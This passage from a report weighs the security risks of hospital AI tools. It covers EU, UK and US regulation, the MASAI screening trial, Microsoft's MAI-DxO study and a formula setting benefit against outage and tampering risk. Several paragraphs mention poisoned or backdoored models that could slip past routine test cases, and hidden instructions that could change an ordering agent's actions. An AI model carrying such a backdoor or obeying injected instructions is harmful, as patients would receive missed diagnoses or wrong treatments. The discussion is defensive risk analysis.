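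The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Either way, a hospital that bought an AI tool for reading scans in 2026 couldn't assume that anyone had checked it against these duties.

The EU's network security directive, known as NIS2, binds hospitals more directly. It requires health providers within its scope to manage backups, plan for disaster recovery, check their suppliers' security and use multi-factor authentication where appropriate. If an incident severely disrupts services or could do so, the provider must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Each country writes the directive into its own law, so the details differ.

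In England, regulations from 2018 require NHS trusts to take proportionate security measures and report incidents that significantly affect their services within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. It would also extend regulation to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and let regulators designate critical suppliers. Regulators could designate a pathology company such as Synnovis, which would put legal duties on the organisation that attackers broke into. An AI supplier might qualify if enough hospitals depended on it.

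### Altered models and disrupted care

No rule described here requires a hospital to check that the model it is running is still the one it approved. Requirements for AI mostly apply before a tool goes on sale, and requirements for hospitals mostly concern patient data and ordinary computers, so neither set covers an intruder replacing a model file on a hospital's server.

Regulators could require suppliers to sign their model files, and require hospitals to verify the signature whenever the software starts and repeat a fixed set of test cases after each update or break-in. These basic checks wouldn't be expensive. They would catch a swapped file and many changed settings, but not a backdoor planted during training.

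Rules give more attention to the reporting of disrupted care. New York's 72-hour reporting rule applies when an incident materially harms a hospital's normal operations, is reasonably likely to do so, or involves ransomware, according to Ropes & Gray's *New York State Adopts Cybersecurity Program and Incident Reporting Requirements for Hospitals* (2024). A hospital that lost the use of its scanners would therefore have to report it even if no records were stolen. Attacks on outside companies can also be reportable, according to Data Protection Report's *New York hospitals have new cybersecurity requirements* (2024), so an attack on an AI supplier could count if it disrupted the hospital.

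A 2022 federal law directs CISA to write a rule requiring critical industries to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA's 2024 draft covered hospitals with at least 100 beds and critical access hospitals. Officials would learn much more from these reports than from the federal breach portal, but the law shields the reports from public disclosure, so researchers might still lack the figures.

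Dameff, speaking with Tully at the same conference, said that without better data "we're flying blind right now". Studying harm requires fairly simple data: when systems went down and came back, how many ambulances and surgical patients the hospital turned away, and which tools staff had to do without. A 72-hour notice can't include most of this because the outage will often still be going on, so regulators would need a second report after recovery.

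### How many hospitals comply

No official count shows how many US hospitals use multi-factor authentication everywhere, separate their medical devices or practise recovery from backups. HHS gives "insufficient compliance" with the existing rule as one reason for replacing it. In 2016 and 2017 audits, it found that only 14% of the care providers and insurers it checked had substantially met their duty to analyse security risks. The audits are strong evidence of a problem at the time, but they are nearly ten years old and not specific to hospitals. The inspector general's later tests cover too few hospitals to give a national rate.

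The first half of the seventh premise is therefore well supported for ordinary network safeguards. Officials in the United States and Europe recommend much the same ones, as do many of the rule's critics. The second half, that hospitals often lack these safeguards, is probably true, but the evidence is old or incomplete. The premise needs rewording for altered models, because researchers have proposed safeguards that regulators haven't yet made a standard for hospitals. A hospital could meet every current US requirement and still be unable to detect that an AI model it uses to read scans had been altered.

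### The dispute over compulsory standards

The best argument for compulsory standards is that a hospital doesn't bear all the harm from its own weak security. When attackers shut down Scripps in San Diego, patients waited longer at other hospitals. A manager deciding whether to pay for network separation may not consider those patients. Unlike voluntary goals, a legal minimum doesn't depend on the manager considering them. Flexible rules have also been in force for more than 20 years, and some hospitals still have weak security.

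Few of the objections are to the safeguards themselves. The EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) reports broad support for encryption, multi-factor authentication and network separation among the more than 4,700 public comments on the federal proposal. The association represents makers of health record software, which would also have to meet the rule. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) notes that a coalition of more than 100 health organisations led by CHIME, an association of health IT executives, has also objected to the proposal.

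The main complaint about the rule is its cost. HHS estimated about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. Commenters thought this far too low and often cited the department's assumption that a yearly compliance audit would take two hours. The EHR Association calculated that a single software developer would need more than 12,700 hours to comply. Developers have an interest in a high estimate, but two hours isn't credible for a hospital's audit either.

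HHS anticipated the cost objection by estimating that the rule would pay for itself if it cut the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16%, or cut the cost per affected person by $35 to $82. If HHS based the per-person figures on the rule's average yearly cost of $6.8 billion, they imply about 194 million people affected a year at $35 and 83 million at $82. The rule would look well worth its cost in a year such as 2024, when hacking affected 259 million people, but not in a year when breaches affected far fewer.

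This calculation counts privacy breaches but places no value on avoiding interruptions to care. Adding known deaths changes the result little. The national study's estimate of extra deaths among Medicare patients works out to about 12 a year. At $13 million per life saved, roughly the figure US agencies use, preventing all of them would be worth about $156 million a year, or around 2% of the cost.

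The comparison understates the rule's value because the study left out many patients and all injuries short of death, and because the costs include those of insurers, clinics and suppliers as well as hospitals. Still, the recorded deaths alone don't justify the whole rule. They better justify a few measures aimed at hospitals' clinical systems, such as multi-factor authentication for remote access, separate networks for devices, and recovery drills.

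Small rural hospitals have the most serious objection. The proposed scans and simulated attacks would apply to organisations of every size, and some small providers have no security staff. Dameff said that rural providers "lose a ton of money" and depend on their communities to rescue them. HHS certified that the rule would not have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small organisations, but it asked whether small or rural ones would struggle with particular requirements. Fining a hospital for failing to separate its network won't help if it can't afford to hire anyone to do the work, so a mandate for these hospitals needs to come with money or shared technicians.

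The EHR Association suggests concentrating on the highest-risk systems. It also wants at least 18 months for large changes such as multi-factor authentication on every device, which might force some organisations to replace equipment. Both ideas are sensible, as long as a longer deadline for old scanners doesn't also delay protection for remote logins, which organisations can usually add without replacing equipment.

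The association also wants the rule to cover only systems that handle patient data or materially affect the security of that data. Hospitals would need to read the second condition broadly, because an intruder may be able to move from a system that holds no patient data, such as the project-management system that federal testers broke into, to more important ones.

Another complaint is that the proposal would have organisations follow "prevailing" encryption standards and "authoritative" password advice without naming any. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) recommends naming the health department's voluntary practices, which a 2015 law required it to develop. Naming them would give hospitals a clear target, but the department last updated the main documents in 2023 and would have to revise them much more often to keep up with attackers or AI tools.

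Hospitals also argue that regulators should put more of the burden on suppliers, which held most of the stolen records. The federal proposal would partly do this by requiring an expert to analyse each supplier's systems every year and the supplier to certify in writing that it had the required safeguards. But a certificate would have helped at Change Healthcare only if the expert had found the one portal that did not comply with the company's own policy.

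## Weighing the benefit of an AI tool against the security risk

Even if all seven premises are true and a hospital isn't ready to host a given AI tool, the hospital may still be right to use it. Hospitals already run scanners with known security flaws because patients would be worse off without scans. If an AI tool finds cancers that doctors miss, waiting a year for better security means missing those cancers for another year. "Do not deploy" follows only if the expected harm from hosting the tool is greater than its benefit, and that balance varies widely between tools.

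### A trial with real patients

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

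Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
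|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the drop in cancers found between screening rounds could easily be chance. The true change could plausibly be anything from a 35% drop to an 18% rise. The trial's aim was to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly succeeded.

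The evidence for a rise in detection is stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found a rise of about 20% that narrowly missed statistical significance. The later figures show a rise of 29%.

Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 appeared between screening rounds. Many of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a good reason to expect better treatment, but the results don't include deaths from breast cancer.

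A hospital buying the software now would probably get a newer version than the trial used. In a study of past examinations, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the trial's version. So the benefit may be larger today, though the trial didn't test that.

### A study with simulated patients

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, reports a much bigger advantage over doctors, but in simulated cases. Its system, MAI-DxO, makes an AI model work through a case as a panel of experts would. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The system gets a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to an answer. A second program replies from the full case report, inventing a realistic result if the report doesn't include the requested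 test. A third program grades the final diagnosis.

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

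The physicians worked alone, whereas a general physician with a baffling case would normally call a specialist. The system still had a large lead on the emergency cases, which are more relevant to most hospitals. But nobody received treatment based on these diagnoses, so the study can't show how many patients would have done better.

The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in the emergency waiting room of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. Physicians will assess the patients independently for comparison. Microsoft hasn't given a start date.

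### A formula for one hospital

A hospital can set the benefit against the risk with a simple sum:

Net benefit per year = B − (p × H) − (q × D)

- B is the benefit expected from the tool in a year.
- p is the chance of an outage in that year.
- H is the extra harm the tool causes in an outage, compared with the same outage at a hospital that never installed it.
- q is the chance in a year that someone alters the tool or its inputs without staff noticing.
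- D is the harm this does before anyone finds out.

Benefits and harms have to be in the same unit, such as deaths. As in the stroke unit example, losing the tool for two weeks only makes B slightly smaller. H covers harm that arises because the hospital changed how it works, for instance by employing fewer radiologists.

An illustrative hospital with 10,000 admissions a year and an average stay of five days has about 137 patients on any given day (10,000 × 5 / 365). In their working paper, McGlave and colleagues estimate that the in-hospital death rate rises by up to 1.2 percentage points among patients present when an attack begins, which would mean about 1.6 extra deaths per attack (137 × 0.012). At an attack rate of 0.6% a year, that averages about 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century. The published estimates give 1.7 to 1.9 deaths per attack, which hardly changes the yearly figure.

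Those deaths followed the loss of records, scans and many other things at once, so a single AI tool could account for only part of them. If its share were a quarter, which is a guess, H would be 0.4 deaths and the tool would cause about 0.0025 deaths a year, or one every 400 years.

The attack rate could rise well above its past average, especially if AI makes break-ins easier. At ten times that average, or 6% a year, attacks would cause about 0.1 deaths a year at this hospital. The tool would account for 0.025 deaths a year, or one every 40 years.

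A tool that prevented one death in every 10,000 admissions would save one life a year in this example, which is 40 times the tool's share of the harm from attacks, even at the higher attack rate. For breast screening, the comparison needs an assumption about survival, because MASAI counted cancers rather than lives saved. A clinic that screened 10,000 women with AI would find about 14 more cancers. If finding them saved one in every hundred of the women who had them, the gain would be 0.14 lives, more than all the deaths from attacks at either rate.

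The risk of an outage is therefore a poor reason to reject a tool that clearly helps patients, though it is a better reason to reject one with no known benefit. The risk can also justify spending on security. US agencies value a life at roughly $13 million, so preventing 0.01 deaths a year is worth about $130,000, which might pay for one security specialist.

### Assumptions behind the result

The calculation probably overstates the deaths, because it applies results for Medicare patients to everyone in the hospital, and younger patients are less likely to die when care gets worse. Some of the patients who died might also have died within weeks without an attack. On the other hand, the attacks in the data happened before 2022, when hospitals relied less on AI. A hospital that has since reorganised its work around AI could do worse in an attack than those hospitals did.

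The estimate of deaths is uncertain. The plausible range for the published result, about 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, would mean 0.5 to 3.2 deaths per attack at this hospital. The attack rate covers only ransomware, not accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage, which may be more frequent but are usually shorter.

### Harm that the calculation leaves out

The figure of 137 counts only patients in the hospital when the attack begins. If admissions fell by a fifth, about another 154 patients would still arrive in the first week. The working paper's estimate for these patients is less certain, but a rise in their death rate of 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points would add 0.7 or 0.8 deaths. The five extra deaths that may have followed the San Diego attack are a pessimistic figure for neighbouring hospitals, because that attack hit four hospitals at once.

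| Deaths included | Per attack | Per year at 0.6% | Per year at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool's assumed quarter share, patients already present | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| All extra deaths, patients already present | 1.6 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Plus patients admitted in the first week | 2.4 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Plus five deaths at neighbouring hospitals | 7.4 | 0.044 | 0.44 |

Even on the pessimistic assumption about neighbours, attacks at the old rate would cause roughly one death every 23 years at or around this hospital. At ten times that rate, they would cause nearly one every two years, enough to outweigh a tool's small benefit if the tool is responsible for much of the harm.

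The formula treats p as fixed, but the tool could also make an attack more likely. Suppose the AI supplier's remote connection raises the hospital's yearly risk from 0.6% to 0.9%. The extra 0.3 percentage points carry the full harm of an attack, not just the harm from losing the tool. Counting only patients already present, that adds about 0.005 deaths a year, twice as many as losing the tool would cause. Securing the connection may therefore do more good than rehearsing how to work without the tool.

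A calculation for one hospital also leaves out the combined harm when a supplier's failure affects many hospitals at once. If 100 hospitals like this one lost the same tool in the same attack, the assumed 0.4 deaths per hospital would total about 40. The real number could be higher, because each hospital's backup plan may rely on sending patients to the others. A health ministry should consider this combined risk even if no single hospital does.

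Alteration is the biggest gap, because nobody knows q, the yearly chance that it happens. A hospital can still divide B by D to find how large q must be to cancel the tool's benefit. If a tool saves one life a year and an altered version would cause ten deaths before anyone noticed, the benefit is gone once q exceeds 10%. If the tool saves only 0.1 lives a year, the limit is 1%. A manager might reasonably feel confident that q is below 10%, but less so that it is below 1%.

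Regular checks reduce D even if q stays unknown. Abtahi and colleagues think poisoning would typically go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. A hospital that ran hidden test cases every month would find a crude change within a month instead of a year, which would cut the harm to about a twelfth. A backdoor could still get past those tests.

### Three tools compared

The formula gives different results for different tools mainly because the tools differ in three ways. A good fallback makes H small, and limits on what a tool can do without approval keep D small. If staff can easily check the tool's work, an alteration is less likely to go unnoticed and will do less harm before someone finds it.

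| Tool | If it fails | What it can do unapproved | How staff can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader of scans | Radiologists still read every scan | Mark an image or ask for another look | Compare it with radiologists and with known cases |
| Note writer | Doctors write their own notes | Produce a draft | Easily after a visit, with difficulty for a long record |
| Agent that places orders | Doctors choose tests and drugs | Start a test or treatment | With difficulty, since each step depends on earlier ones |

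A second reader is easiest to accept if it only adds to the radiologists' work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. Losing the software would leave women with ordinary screening, so H is close to zero. If someone altered it to find nothing, the two radiologists would still find what they normally do.

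MASAI's arrangement saves more work but has a weaker fallback. If a clinic had cut its reading staff by the full 44%, going back to having two people read each woman's X-rays would take nearly 80% more time than the remaining staff had. In a three-week outage at a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year, about 575 women would be due for screening. The staff could read the X-rays of about 320, and the other 255 would have to wait. A few weeks' delay does little harm in routine screening, but the same staff cuts would be dangerous in a department that reads emergency head scans.

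An altered model could also give cancers low scores, so that only one radiologist read them. A clinic can easily test for crude tampering by running the software on known cancers. The current version should give the top score to about 93 out of 100, so a clinic that got 60 would know something was wrong. On this evidence, a clinic can reasonably use the software before its network is fully secure, provided it isolates the software's server and can bring back second readers.

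An AI note writer does little harm when it fails, and its main benefit is saved time, so money may be a better unit than deaths for comparing its benefit and risk. McGlave and colleagues estimate in a working paper that an average hospital loses about $1.5 million in revenue in an attack, not counting the cost of investigations and lawyers. With a 0.6% chance of an attack each year, the expected loss is about $9,000 a year, and losing the note writer would account for little of it.

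How easily a doctor can check an AI tool's output depends on the task. A doctor who has just seen the patient can spot an invented symptom in a draft visit note, but one who asks for a summary of 300 pages can't easily see that it leaves out a disease, and other AI tools may later use the summary as fact. A hospital could therefore allow drafts of visit notes well before it allows summaries of long records. It also has to consider privacy, which a count of deaths doesn't measure, because the supplier may hold recordings of what patients told their doctors.

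The agent may offer the largest benefit, but it is the hardest to justify. If a system like MAI-DxO corrected an otherwise fatal misdiagnosis in one of every 2,000 admissions, it would save five lives a year at the illustrative hospital, about 500 times as many as attacks would take there at the old rate. Nobody has measured such an effect, but the test scores make it plausible enough to consider.

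A wrong order in Microsoft's simulation only lowers the score or raises the estimated cost, but in a hospital it can expose a patient to a risky procedure or the wrong drug. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests of these agents should cover the safety of the process as well as the final answer. Microsoft's test measures accuracy and cost, so it doesn't show whether each step was safe or whether a hidden instruction could change the orders.

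Most of the benefit probably comes from the agent's diagnosis, not from its permission to place orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with full permission would save two lives a year, but an altered version would cause ten deaths. The expected harm exceeds the benefit if the chance of alteration is above 20% a year. If a doctor has to approve each order, the delay might reduce the benefit to 1.8 lives, but the doctor's checks might reduce the harm to two deaths, which would raise the limit to 90%. Approval would help much less if doctors approved orders without reading them.

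A hospital that wants such a system now could let it suggest diagnoses and tests after the doctor has written down an independent opinion. That would keep the doctor in practice for an outage and create a record of disagreements that could reveal tampering. The hospital can wait to let the system place orders until there are results from real patients and from tests in which someone tries to mislead it.
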